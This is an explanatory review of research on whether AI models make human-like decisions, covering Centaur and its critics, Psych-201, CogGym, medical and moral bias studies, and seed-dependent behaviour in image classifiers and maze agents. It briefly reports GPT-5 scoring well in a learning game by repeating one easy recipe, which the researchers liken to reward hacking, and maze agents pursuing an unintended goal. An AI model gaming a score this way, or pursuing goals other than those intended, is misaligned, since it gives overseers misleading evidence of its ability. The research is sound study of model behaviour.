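Similarity judgements are useful when there is no decision to make. The researcher presents three objects, such as a tomato, a banana and a fire engine, and asks for the odd one out. Someone who picks the fire engine is grouping by kind, while someone who picks the banana is grouping by colour. After thousands of these triplets, the researcher counts how often people and the model kept each pair together, and correlates the two sets of counts. A high correlation suggests that the model organises its concepts roughly as people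 do, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model uses them. For example, a medical model might group drugs as doctors do and still recommend the wrong one.

### Which people?

All of these measures need a reference group, but the group's average is often a poor basis for comparison. Suppose half of a group accept every gamble and the other half reject every gamble. A model that accepts half the gambles at random would match the group's average acceptance rate but resemble none of its members.

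Real participants in the two-step task show a similar pattern. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) plotted how much each person planned and found two peaks, one for people who mostly plan and one for people who mostly repeat whatever was rewarded, with mixtures in between. A model that planned exactly as much as the average person would fall between the peaks, where there are fewer people. It's better to compare the full distribution across people with the distribution across the model's runs.

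One could instead ask a model to match a particular individual. In a 2026 study, Binz and colleagues placed details such as a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire results before the record of the experiment. This hardly changed the predictions of that person's choices. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 in Cohen's $d$, which measures a difference in standard deviations, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. A few earlier choices can be far more useful. A model that had seen a single choice by one of the all-or-nothing gamblers could predict all the rest.

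For a working system, experts may be the right comparison. The insurer with the taxi claims has little reason to want a system that decides like the general public. Experienced claims handlers might ask for repair records, as the designers intended. But they might also have biases, so the insurer would need to test them before using them as the standard.

Binz and colleagues acknowledge that the data in their 2025 study come mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. A high score on those data is therefore evidence that a model decides like people in those societies. If a developer plans to release a system in several countries, it would make sense to report a score for each, since a pooled average could hide a poor match in one.

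### Centaur

Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues trained directly on human choices, is the best test so far of what a high score means. Training for human-likeness is a much stronger intervention than choosing among finished variants, so if selecting for human-likeness could give a developer a model that reasons like a person, Centaur should show signs of it.

The training data, Psych-101, cover 160 psychological experiments, 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. Binz and colleagues wrote out each participant's session as text, from the instructions to the last response. They then took Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights, added 0.15% more weights, and adjusted only the new ones. They trained the model to give high probabilities to what participants chose, but not to predict the rest of the text. Training took about five days on one chip.

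They kept back data from a tenth of the participants for testing, along with several experiments that differed from anything in Psych-101. For comparison, they tested the original Llama and psychological models each built for one kind of task. The table gives average negative log-likelihoods.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
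| Two-step task with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A slot-machine task with three machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

The gap between 0.58 and 0.44 is like raising the probability given to a typical human choice from 56% to 64%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also beat Llama on the new story, the new structure and the new subject. Binz and colleagues report good results on six further kinds of experiment. When Centaur played by itself, it earned about as much as people on one slot-machine task (54.1 points against 52.8) and reproduced both peaks in the two-step task. They presented this work as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind.

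The comparison put the specialised models at a disadvantage, which makes Centaur's better results less impressive. Binz and colleagues gave each specialised model one set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur could use a participant's earlier choices to adjust to that person's habits. Namazova and colleagues point out that psychologists normally fit such models to each individual.

### Was Centaur reading the task?

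Critics soon asked whether Centaur was using the experiments at all. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur could beat specialised models even when they gave it no task. On other tasks, it did worse than the specialised models when they removed the record of earlier choices. They concluded that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

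Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further on four tasks that Centaur had predicted especially well. In one of them, people learn which trees grow best in two gardens and press one key to plant a tree or another, J, to reject it. Liu and Ding altered the text in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the account of each round.
- They deleted everything except the participant's choices.
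- They replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time, whatever else the text said.

When Liu and Ding removed the instructions or replaced them with false ones, Centaur still predicted people better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When they left only the choices, it did so on two of the four. They concluded that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But they also found that it predicted significantly better with the original text in every comparison, so it was using at least some of what they removed.

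The false instruction is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Centaur was trained to predict what participants did, not to follow instructions. If a record begins with an order to press J but then shows the person pressing both keys, a good predictor should expect them to keep ignoring the order. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) makes the related point that Centaur only ever has one task, continuing a story about somebody in an experiment. Deleting the instructions isn't conclusive either, because the account of each round still describes the tree, the choice and the points, and a reader could work out most of the task from that. The results with choices alone are harder to dismiss.

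Oh and Gobet tested the shortcut idea on a larger scale. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101, using much the same method, and removed information from 27 experiments in stages. To measure what was left, they calculated

$$R=\frac{\ln k-\text{NLL}_{\text{altered}}}{\ln k-\text{NLL}_{\text{original}}}$$

where NLL is the average negative log-likelihood and $\ln k$ is the cost of guessing among $k$ options. $R$ is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model is reduced to guessing. For example, in a task with two options, a rise in average cost from 0.44 to 0.48 gives an $R$ of 0.84.

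In the eight models Oh and Gobet analysed most closely, removing the instructions left an average $R$ of 0.84, consistent with Liu and Ding's conclusion that instructions matter little. But when Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of each round with vague phrases such as "some points", $R$ fell to −0.12, worse than guessing. With only the choices and a minimal instruction, it was −0.26. Shuffling the earlier rounds barely affected predictions of odd-one-out judgements, where order is irrelevant, but did affect predictions in a task where each offer depended on the previous answer.

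This is good evidence that a model trained on Psych-101 *can* use what participants saw, and that the sequence of choices alone is not enough for most tasks. It doesn't show that Centaur does so, because Oh and Gobet did not run these tests on that larger model. Some of the loss may also come from the models not having been trained on records with the details blanked out.

Their results also suggest caution about the headline score, because a model can evidently become very good at predicting people in familiar experiments while learning rather little that carries over to new ones. On new participants in familiar experiments, their models scored almost the same, and one with 0.6 billion weights could match a 70-billion-weight copy of Centaur if training adjusted enough of its weights. Their scores were much further apart on 18 new experiments. All 14 models beat the best language model that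 lacked this training on the familiar experiments, but only three did so on the new ones.

### What happened when Centaur played by itself

Namazova and colleagues let Centaur make its own choices in three tasks. In the first, one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds swap after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but it adapted less well to the swap when it played the task itself, and in some runs it never adapted.

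In the second task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model, but when it played the task itself, it didn't explore more with six choices left. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration on the same task. The two teams looked at different statistics, which may explain the conflict. The conflict is a good reason to decide in advance which features of behaviour a model has to reproduce. The third task, sorting cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning, was not in Centaur's training data. Centaur did worse than the specialised model at both prediction and play, and made many more errors than people do.

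Other critics looked for human limits in Centaur and didn't find them. Science (2025) reported complaints that it could recall far too many digits and respond at superhuman speed. *Centaur: A model without a theory* describes wildly implausible behaviour under simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions, and argues that nobody had put the model through a severe test. Memory limits matter because someone who can hold only a handful of digits in mind has to simplify a long problem, and many psychologists would explain some human errors that way. A model without that limit could learn to predict the same errors without having to simplify the problem.

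Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the Centaur team had not answered its questions about Liu and Ding's study by publication. Binz, Centaur's lead author, has since conceded some of the general point, though not in direct reply to those questions. In the 2026 grant proposal *Modeling the Integrated minD At Scale*, Binz describes Centaur as a black box that is "not explanatory in itself" and accepts that a good fit to human data doesn't guarantee human-like behaviour. Binz also plans a benchmark to check whether models reproduce known psychological effects when they act by themselves.

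The best evidence for Centaur came in 2026, when Binz and colleagues tested it on new tasks from Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101. Centaur predicted people better than its starting model did, with a $d$ of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10, so the data are consistent with values from about 0.08 to 0.48. This small but real improvement on tasks it had never seen makes it unlikely that Centaur had merely memorised the old ones. But the result is about prediction, so it does not answer Namazova and colleagues' objection.

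### From behaviour to reasoning

Even a model that passed all these tests might not reason as people do. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with two standard methods for sorting a list. Mergesort splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. Quicksort picks one entry, puts smaller entries on one side and larger ones on the other, and repeats this on each side. Both return the same sorted list, so you can't tell from the output which one was used. In their view, making the same errors is therefore necessary but not sufficient for having the same strategy.

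In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call it an "ascription fallacy" to treat a human-level result as a sign of a human-like process. Centaur was trained to match people's choices, so a good match was likely whatever process produced it. Da Pelo and colleagues also tested other language models on the two-step task. These models weren't trained on the task but could look up a description of how it works, and some fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the objection more bluntly, calling Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

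Behaviour is better at ruling explanations out than at confirming them. If a model's errors are unrelated to people's, and people's errors are strongly related to one another's, the model probably isn't using their strategy. People's errors have to be related because two people with the same strategy could still slip up at random on different items. Even then, as Firestone warned, a difference in eyesight or memory could explain why the model's errors differ from people's.

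A developer who cares about intended reasoning can learn a good deal from behaviour without settling any of this. The insurer mainly needs to know whether the system's answer changes when the proportion of blue cabs changes and stays the same when only the company's name changes. Well-controlled experiments can establish this for the situations they cover, but they can't guarantee that the system will rely on the same things in untested situations. Examining the model's internals could help with that.

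Binz and colleagues used Centaur's internal activity to predict brain scans of 94 people performing the two-step task, and the predictions were better than those from Llama's activity. In a second study, in which five people read short sentences, the average improvement in correlation was only 0.007. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that a model and a brain can show related patterns just because both are responding to the same task, and they found that models without Centaur's training could also match brain activity well. These matches are correlations, so they don't show that the model's activity plays the same part in its decisions as brain activity does in a person's.

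Changing the model's activity would be a more direct test. A researcher might find a pattern inside the taxi model that varies with the proportion of blue cabs, then change it to what it would be if blue cabs were common, while leaving the text alone. If the answer moves towards blue by roughly the right amount, the model is using the proportion. Otherwise, if the answer doesn't move, the pattern probably accompanies the decision without affecting it. Binz and colleagues suggest sparse autoencoders, which could help find such a pattern by separating a network's activity into features that a researcher can examine one at a time.

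Claims about human reasoning are also hard to test because researchers cannot edit a person's thoughts about taxis. They have to compare the model's mechanism with a psychological theory instead, and psychologists have inferred most of those theories from behaviour. Binz's proposal includes a sensible check on this kind of inference, in which researchers would generate behaviour from artificial models with known mechanisms and see whether their methods recover the right mechanism from the behaviour alone.

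## How closely do current language models match human decisions?

Early language models often made the same intuitive mistakes as people, such as answering $3 to the puzzle about the chair and the coat. Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that these mistakes had largely disappeared in ChatGPT. Newer models may have simply been better at puzzles, or post-training may have moved them away from human decisions more generally. To find out, researchers had to compare assistants like ChatGPT with their base models on many kinds of decision.

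### Assistants predict people slightly worse than base models do

Binz and colleagues made that comparison in 2026 with Psych-201, a set of transcripts from hundreds of psychological experiments. It contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants, roughly three and a half times as many people as the data behind Centaur. It includes several studies of child development and of different cultures. In one experiment, participants saw strings of letters and pressed one key for English words and another for anything else. In a sample transcript, someone rejects "bunkpunk", accepts "bloodshed" and wrongly rejects "seaplane", so a model must assign some probability to the mistake to predict this person well.

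The researchers tested three families of open models (Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3) on held-out participants. For each experiment, they compared the negative log-likelihoods of a base model and its post-trained version, expressed the difference as Cohen's $d$, and averaged over experiments. The base model predicted better in almost every comparison. On average, post-training worsened predictions by $d$ = 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models extended to handle images.

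These effects are small. A $d$ of 0.14 means that if the scores follow a bell curve and you draw one at random from each model, the reasoning model's score will be worse about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Centaur's gain on new tasks was twice as large. But these effects were nearly always in the same direction across model families, sizes and types of post-training, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

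Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation either. If post-training only made a model's probabilities more extreme, its most probable choice would stay the same and match the person's choice just as often. Binz and colleagues counted these matches in the experiments with a fixed set of options, and post-trained models did worse on this measure too. Post-training must therefore have changed some of the models' most probable choices, although overconfidence may still account for part of the loss.

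The gap has also grown. For Qwen's instruction-following models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same period, so the newer assistants may have improved too, but by less than their base models.

Post-training reduced the match with human decisions most in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that a base model predicts how people handle language well because it learned from human language, and that reasoning training replaces human shortcuts with correct answers. These explanations are plausible, but they didn't test them. Describing the participant to the model hardly helped overall, and it didn't help in studies of child development either, even though age is known to affect behaviour there.

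Assistants are also rarely given a transcript of someone else's session. The researchers measured the probability of each recorded choice directly, so reasoning models could not write out their steps first. They also left out the formatting that normally marks a user's message, but this seems to have helped the assistants, whose predictions got worse when it was restored. Psych-201 is therefore strong evidence about which models predict people best, but weaker evidence about how assistants make their own decisions.

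### Preferences look more human than beliefs

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked models to make their own decisions on sixteen classic questions from psychology. They sorted each answer as rational, human-like or other, where "human-like" meant the irrational answer that most people give. Six questions concerned preferences, such as how much risk to accept, and ten concerned beliefs, such as how likely something is.

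One of the preference questions has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a further $500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the $500. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most people gamble. Yet both parts offer the same choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so someone who cares only about how much money they end up with should choose the same way twice. Bini and colleagues counted taking the certain amount both times as rational. They classified gambling both times as "other", which seems harsh, because a person who enjoys risk could consistently do that.

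They put each question to each model 100 times. The table shows the results for the largest model in each of four families.

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Smaller and older models showed the same pattern less strongly. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to only one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro answered only two belief questions correctly. So as models improved, their preferences became more human-like and their beliefs less so.

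Two tasks closer to finance gave similar results. People who forecast a fluctuating series tend to expect each movement to last longer than it does. Smaller models made this mistake too, while larger models from the same families came close to the true pattern. But when models decided how much to invest after seeing a chart of a share's price, the larger ones were more human-like, because visually striking parts of the chart influenced their decisions more. Telling a model to think like a rational investor made its answers to the sixteen questions only modestly more rational.

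Bini and colleagues guess that models learn human preferences from human feedback during post-training. This seems to conflict with Psych-201, where post-training made models less human-like. Bini and colleagues' data can't show whether the guess is right, because they tested only finished models, which differed in size, training data and post-training all at once. A more important reason for the split between preferences and beliefs may be that a capable model can calculate the answer to a question about beliefs, but not how much risk to prefer. The questions are also famous, so the usual human answers may have appeared in the models' training data. Developers have since replaced all twelve models in the study, so it is unclear whether the split still exists.

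### Gathering evidence

People often have to choose what to find out before they decide. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, built a game that separates looking for evidence from using it. There are four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player gets 2 to 15 presses, without knowing how many, and then must name the biased button. In each round the game may block up to three buttons.

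A single green is much more informative than a single red. One red raises the probability that a button is the biased one from 25% to 37.5%, whereas one green lowers it to about 6%. A good player combines these results correctly and chooses presses that help distinguish between the buttons that could still be the biased one.

Forty-six people played 100 games each, and each model played at least 1,400. People named the right button about 61% of the time, as did the best model, GPT-5 mini. To find out where players lost points, the researchers calculated how often each player would have won by drawing the best possible conclusion from the evidence collected. The amount by which a player's actual win rate fell short of that figure measures poor use of evidence. To measure poor collection of evidence, they compared that figure with the results of a program they had trained to choose presses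 almost optimally.

When models reasoned step by step, they used evidence much better, and some matched or beat people, but their choice of presses improved only a little. The best models chose presses almost as well as the weaker three-quarters of human players, but the top quarter were clearly better. A fitted equation also showed that reasoning moved models closer to people in how they weighed evidence but left a gap in how they looked for it. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The people were playing in a live competition, so they may have tried harder than participants usually do.

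### Choosing a goal

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which players choose their own goals, whereas the button game's goal is fixed. The player is an apprentice alchemist who can try brewing any of six potions. Each potion has a secret recipe of two or four ingredients in a fixed order. After some practice, the player makes 144 attempts, choosing a potion each time, and then takes a surprise test on all six. Players earn nothing for learning the recipes.

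The researchers compared 175 people with five models, each of which played a text version of the game 50 times. They also had a newer model, GPT-5.4, play through a web page like the one people used.

| Player | Correct during free choice | Correct in the surprise test | Chose the same potion again | Chose a two-ingredient potion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 62% |
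| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 62% |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 (web page) | 27% | 18% | 84% | 93% |

People tended to work through the potions and then rehearse the recipes they had found. GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and brewed it over and over, so it did very well until the test. Molinaro and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the designers didn't intend. The comparison may be unfair, since players weren't told to learn every recipe, but GPT-5 certainly chose a different goal from most people.

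Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that an average can be misleading. It chose two-ingredient potions 62% of the time, almost exactly as often as people did. But in every run it chose the first potion on the list most often and hardly ever tried another. That potion happened to need two ingredients in most runs and four in the rest.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people, though its runs varied far less than people do. For every model, the typical run was less similar to its closest human match than people were to theirs. Asking the models to act as student participants made little difference. Reasoning step by step raised GPT-5's test score from 22% to 32%, still half the human score. The main comparison used GPT-5's lowest reasoning setting, so it probably understates the model's ability, but GPT-5.4 used a medium setting and did no better in the test.

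The researchers also tested the models on a fishing game in which people tend to stick with a goal after a better one comes along. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 were about as persistent as people, and GPT-5 was more persistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never switched goals, and Centaur abandoned them too soon. Qwen3 still filled fewer nets than people, partly because it chose worse new goals when it switched.

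### Medical decisions

A model can be more biased than doctors on one medical question and less biased on another. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes an experiment by Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier, who wrote ten clinical scenarios in two versions, one worded to trigger a bias and one neutral. They had GPT-4 answer each as 500 imaginary clinicians. When the scenario gave survival rates for lung cancer surgery, 75% of the answers recommended the operation, compared with only 12% when it gave the equivalent death rates. Among physicians in earlier studies of a similar scenario, the difference was 34 percentage points, compared with 63 for GPT-4.

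GPT-4 showed a bias in nine of the ten scenarios. For example, it judged the same treatment inappropriate in 85% of answers when the patient did badly and in none when the patient did well. The exception was a medical problem similar to the taxi puzzle, in which the clinician has to combine a test result with how common the disease is. Doctors often get this wrong, but GPT-4 was right more than 90% of the time whether the disease was common or rare. This fits what Bini and colleagues found, since the right answer can be calculated.

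Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no framing effect in the surgery scenario, and some of its other biases ran in the opposite direction from people's. Both models in the experiment are long out of date, and the 500 imaginary clinicians were one model answering 500 prompts. The experiment shows that finished assistants can have large biases, but a hospital would have to test its own model for the same ones.

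*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared models with psychologists and psychiatrists in assessments of neurodevelopmental disorders. It reports that the models reproduced both the experts' bias and their inconsistency. If so, agreement with experts would be a poor measure of quality on this task.

A bias in a medical model isn't necessarily evidence that the model reasons like a person. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six older models with simulated patients who suggested a wrong diagnosis. When GPT-3.5 Turbo made a mistake, it gave the patient's suggested diagnosis 81% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 47% of the time. Doctors may well be prone to the same error, but without their answers to the same cases, we can't tell whether these models are more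 or less suggestible than doctors.

### Moral dilemmas

Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, gave GPT models and people dilemmas like the trolley problem and found a pronounced mismatch between their responses. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their total consequences, would divert it, but someone who gives priority to a rule against killing might refuse.

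A 2026 version of their study covers more models (abstract quoted in Roth, 2026, *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*). GPT-4 was strongly utilitarian and largely ignored instructions to decide by rules instead. The reasoning model o3-mini followed those instructions but did not balance rules against consequences when asked to. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo also leaned heavily towards consequences, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human respondents.

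How closely a model matches people also depends on the details of the story. In *Between Rules and Reality*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas with added information about consequences, emotions or relationships. The additions made almost every model more willing to break a rule. They also influenced people, but the kinds of information that influenced people most were different from those that influenced the models most. A developer who compared a model with people only on dilemmas without this information could therefore miss a difference that appears when the story includes a friend or relative.

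People also disagree with one another about right and wrong. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues collected 1,618 real-life dilemmas and the range of human verdicts on each. Models reproduced those verdicts only where people largely agreed. A model would therefore look much more human when tested on easy moral cases than on contested ones.

### Everyday judgement and the newest models

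*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of newer models. It includes 258 experiments from 100 papers, collected with help from more than 30 laboratories. Most test common-sense judgments, such as who is to blame for an accident, what someone believes, what a remark means or how objects will move. An AI agent converted each experiment into a standard format, and researchers checked the result against the original. The same file generates both a web page for people and a prompt for models.

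The study tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, running each one ten times on every question. Its main measure is $R^2$, the squared correlation between a model's average answers and people's. To estimate how high a score could reasonably go, the study calculated how well the answers of one half of the human participants matched those of the other half.

| | Text | Images | Video |
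|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| People compared with people | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

On text, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.55 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.51, about the same as the much older GPT-4o at 0.52. Centaur scored only 0.42. The video result is less certain. Gemini scored 0.43 on video overall but only 0.23 on the experiments for which Wu and colleagues could measure human agreement. Those experiments make up most of the video set, so the two scores are hard to reconcile, though video is the weakest area by either one.

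Some mismatches are plainly failures of ability. In one experiment, people had to identify an object covered by a cloth. Of 29 participants, 97% recognised a bicycle, but Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose a table every time. Other mismatches are harder to call mistakes. People read that a friend was asked whether a new laptop was expensive and answered "It cost $51". They then rated how likely various prices were, giving the literal $51 only about 19% and spreading the rest over figures such as $50, $500 and $1,000. Gemini gave $51 100% in every run. A more capable model would presumably recognise the bicycle, but it might well still interpret the $51 literally.

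To check whether low scores might come from bad human data, Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants. Their average answers matched the original ones with an $R^2$ of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini. Memory of the published papers doesn't seem to explain much of Gemini's scores either. Gemini could name the source of 29 of 175 experiments, but how well it recalled a title had no clear relation to how well it matched people.

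They also argue that the models' differences from people aren't explained by the models being better at the tasks. Only 11 of the experiments reported accuracy, and on those people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, a gap too small to show which was more accurate. Where Gemini was more accurate relative to people, it also matched them more closely. This is a fair argument about the tasks they chose, but they deliberately chose tasks that people do well. It is weak evidence about puzzles like the taxi one, where most people are wrong.

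Even a model that matches the average human answer may vary far less than people do. Over repeated runs, GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the variability found among people, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38% and Claude Opus 4.7 about 10%. But when Gemini was asked to estimate how a group of people would answer, its estimates came much closer to the human spread.

### Why the studies seem to conflict

Reasoning training made models less human-like in Psych-201, but step-by-step reasoning made them more human-like in the button game. Larger models matched people better in CogGym and on questions about preferences, but less well on questions about beliefs.

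Improving a model's ability can make it more or less like people, depending largely on how good people are at the task. People use evidence fairly well in the button game, so a model starts to resemble them as it learns to use evidence properly. But most people neglect how common a disease is, and a model that learns to take this into account becomes less like them.

The studies also compare different pairs of models. Binz and colleagues compared each assistant with its own base model, whereas Wu and colleagues mostly compared assistants with one another. A large assistant can match people better than a small one does and still match them slightly worse than its own base model.

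How closely a model appears to match people also depends on the scoring method. Suppose 70% of people give the typical human answer to a question, and a model gives that answer in all 100 runs. Bini and colleagues would count the model as completely human-like. CogGym's correlation could also be high, as long as the model's most common answers are also the most common among people, but the model's variability would be zero. If the model gives the typical answer a probability of 99.9%, its negative log-likelihood would be very poor.

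These results may also be out of date. The sixteen-question study and the GPT-4 medical experiment tested systems that developers replaced long ago. The button game and most of the potion results concern models from 2025. Even CogGym's newest models, from April 2026, already have successors, so its scores may not hold for the systems people use now.

The cleanest way to measure the effect of post-training is to compare an assistant with its own base model, but this is becoming harder. The best predictor of people's behavior in Psych-201 was the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which is two generations old. Base models aren't available in the larger sizes for the latest Qwen generations.

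## Do models trained in the same way decide differently?

A probe task can help choose between tied variants only if they decide differently. To test whether they do, several teams have trained many copies of a small model, changing only the seed. The copies differ, sometimes by a lot, but there is much less evidence about large language models.

### Fifteen networks and shape bias

Ritter and colleagues adapted their 2017 test from experiments on how children learn words. The network gets two labelled pictures and then a third, called the probe, which has to take one of the two labels. One labelled picture matches the probe in shape and the other matches it in colour. In one example the probe is a silver tuning fork, the shape match is a black tuning fork, and the colour match is a silver guitar capo. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the probe takes the label of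 whichever picture has the closest numbers. The shape bias is

$$B_s=\frac{\text{probes that take the shape match's label}}{\text{all probes}}$$

so 1 means always shape, 0 means always colour, and 0.5 means no overall preference.

The paper's description of the main picture set swaps the two matches, defining the shape match as the picture that shares the probe's colour. This is almost certainly a slip, because the terms have their usual meanings in the description of a second picture set and in all the conclusions.

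Ritter and colleagues trained 15 copies of Inception, an image classifier, that differed only in random seed. The copies had nearly identical accuracy. On pictures from a developmental psychology laboratory, their mean shape bias was 0.628, with a standard deviation of 0.049. On pictures that one of the researchers collected from the web, it was 0.958, with a standard deviation of 0.037. On the laboratory pictures, the correlation between shape bias and accuracy was 0.15 and not significant (p = 0.29). Fifteen networks are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the accuracies were so close that a developer could hardly have used them to guess which copy favoured shape most.

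The bias also changed during training. At the start, the networks leaned slightly towards colour on the laboratory pictures, with a mean of 0.448. They began to prefer shape early in training, and the bias then fluctuated within each network by up to three standard deviations. A developer who stopped the same run at a different point could therefore get a different bias.

Ritter and colleagues then built a Matching Network on top of the trained classifiers. It was better at learning a category from one picture (93.2% accuracy against 87.6%), but its shape bias was statistically indistinguishable from that of the underlying classifier and stayed constant while the Matching Network trained. They kept the classifier's weights fixed, so the Matching Network depended on the classifier's output, which makes the result less surprising. It still matters to developers who build on someone else's model,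 because their systems can inherit its biases.

How much do the 15 copies really differ? The laboratory set has only 50 triples, made from ten sets of objects on five backgrounds each, so one standard deviation is about two and a half triples. A typical network chose shape on somewhere between 29 and 34 of them. Now suppose all 15 networks had exactly the same tendency, and each chose shape on any given triple with probability 0.628. Their scores would still have a standard deviation of

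$$\sqrt{\frac{0.628\times 0.372}{50}}\approx 0.068$$

which is more than Ritter and colleagues observed. The networks certainly gave different answers to these 50 triples. But they may have disagreed only about a few borderline pictures, in which case a fresh set of triples would rank them differently. A larger test could settle this, as could a check on whether the copies that favour shape on one half of the pictures also favour it on the other half.

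### A thousand agents in a maze

A later experiment used far more copies and test items. In 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues had rewarded agents for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agents usually went for the gem. If the designers wanted the agents to find lines, this is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal other than the intended one.

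In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) simplified the maze until one training run took 40 minutes on a graphics chip instead of 40 hours. This let them train more than 1,000 agents and watch them for over 10 million episodes. The random seed determined an agent's starting weights and training mazes.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested the first 100 agents on 1,000 mazes each. Most chose the yellow gem over the red line, as before, and a few had no preference. Then they replaced the red line with a green one. Many agents now chose the green line, while others still chose the gem. Both groups found their way around equally well. Chance seems to have given some agents a preference for shape and others a preference for colour.

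The explanation is mostly how computers store pictures. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is red plus green, so a yellow line shows up in two of the grids, and an agent can find it using either one.

| Object | In the red grid | In the green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (used in training) | A line | A line |
| Red line | A line | Nothing |
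| Green line | Nothing | A line |
| Yellow gem | A gem | A gem |

An agent that has learned to use only the red grid, when choosing between a green line and a yellow gem, detects only the gem and goes to it, as if it preferred the colour yellow. An agent that uses only the green grid detects both objects. To this agent, the green line looks exactly like the line it trained on, so it goes to the line, as if it preferred the shape.

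By this reasoning, agents that use the red grid should choose a red line over the gem, but few did at first. Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced this to the maze's background textures, which were unevenly spread across the three grids. When they trained new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. Even so, an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for only about 56% of the variation in its choices between a red line and a yellow gem. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

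Finally, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which shows up in all three grids, and gave them 11 choices between two objects. Agent-439 was the only capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Each choice was tested in 1,000 mazes, so measurement noise doesn't explain this preference. But the researchers had searched a large table of results for oddities, and one case in 512 is weak evidence of how common such agents are. If the rate is 1 in 512, a developer who trains ten copies has about a 2% chance of getting one.

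### Underspecification

The maze agents had more than one good way to find the line, and the training didn't favor any of them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this underspecification. Training is underspecified if many different models have close to the lowest possible average error on new data of the same kind as their training data. The usual test score measures only this error, so it can't distinguish between these models, and an arbitrary detail such as the random seed determines which one the developer gets.

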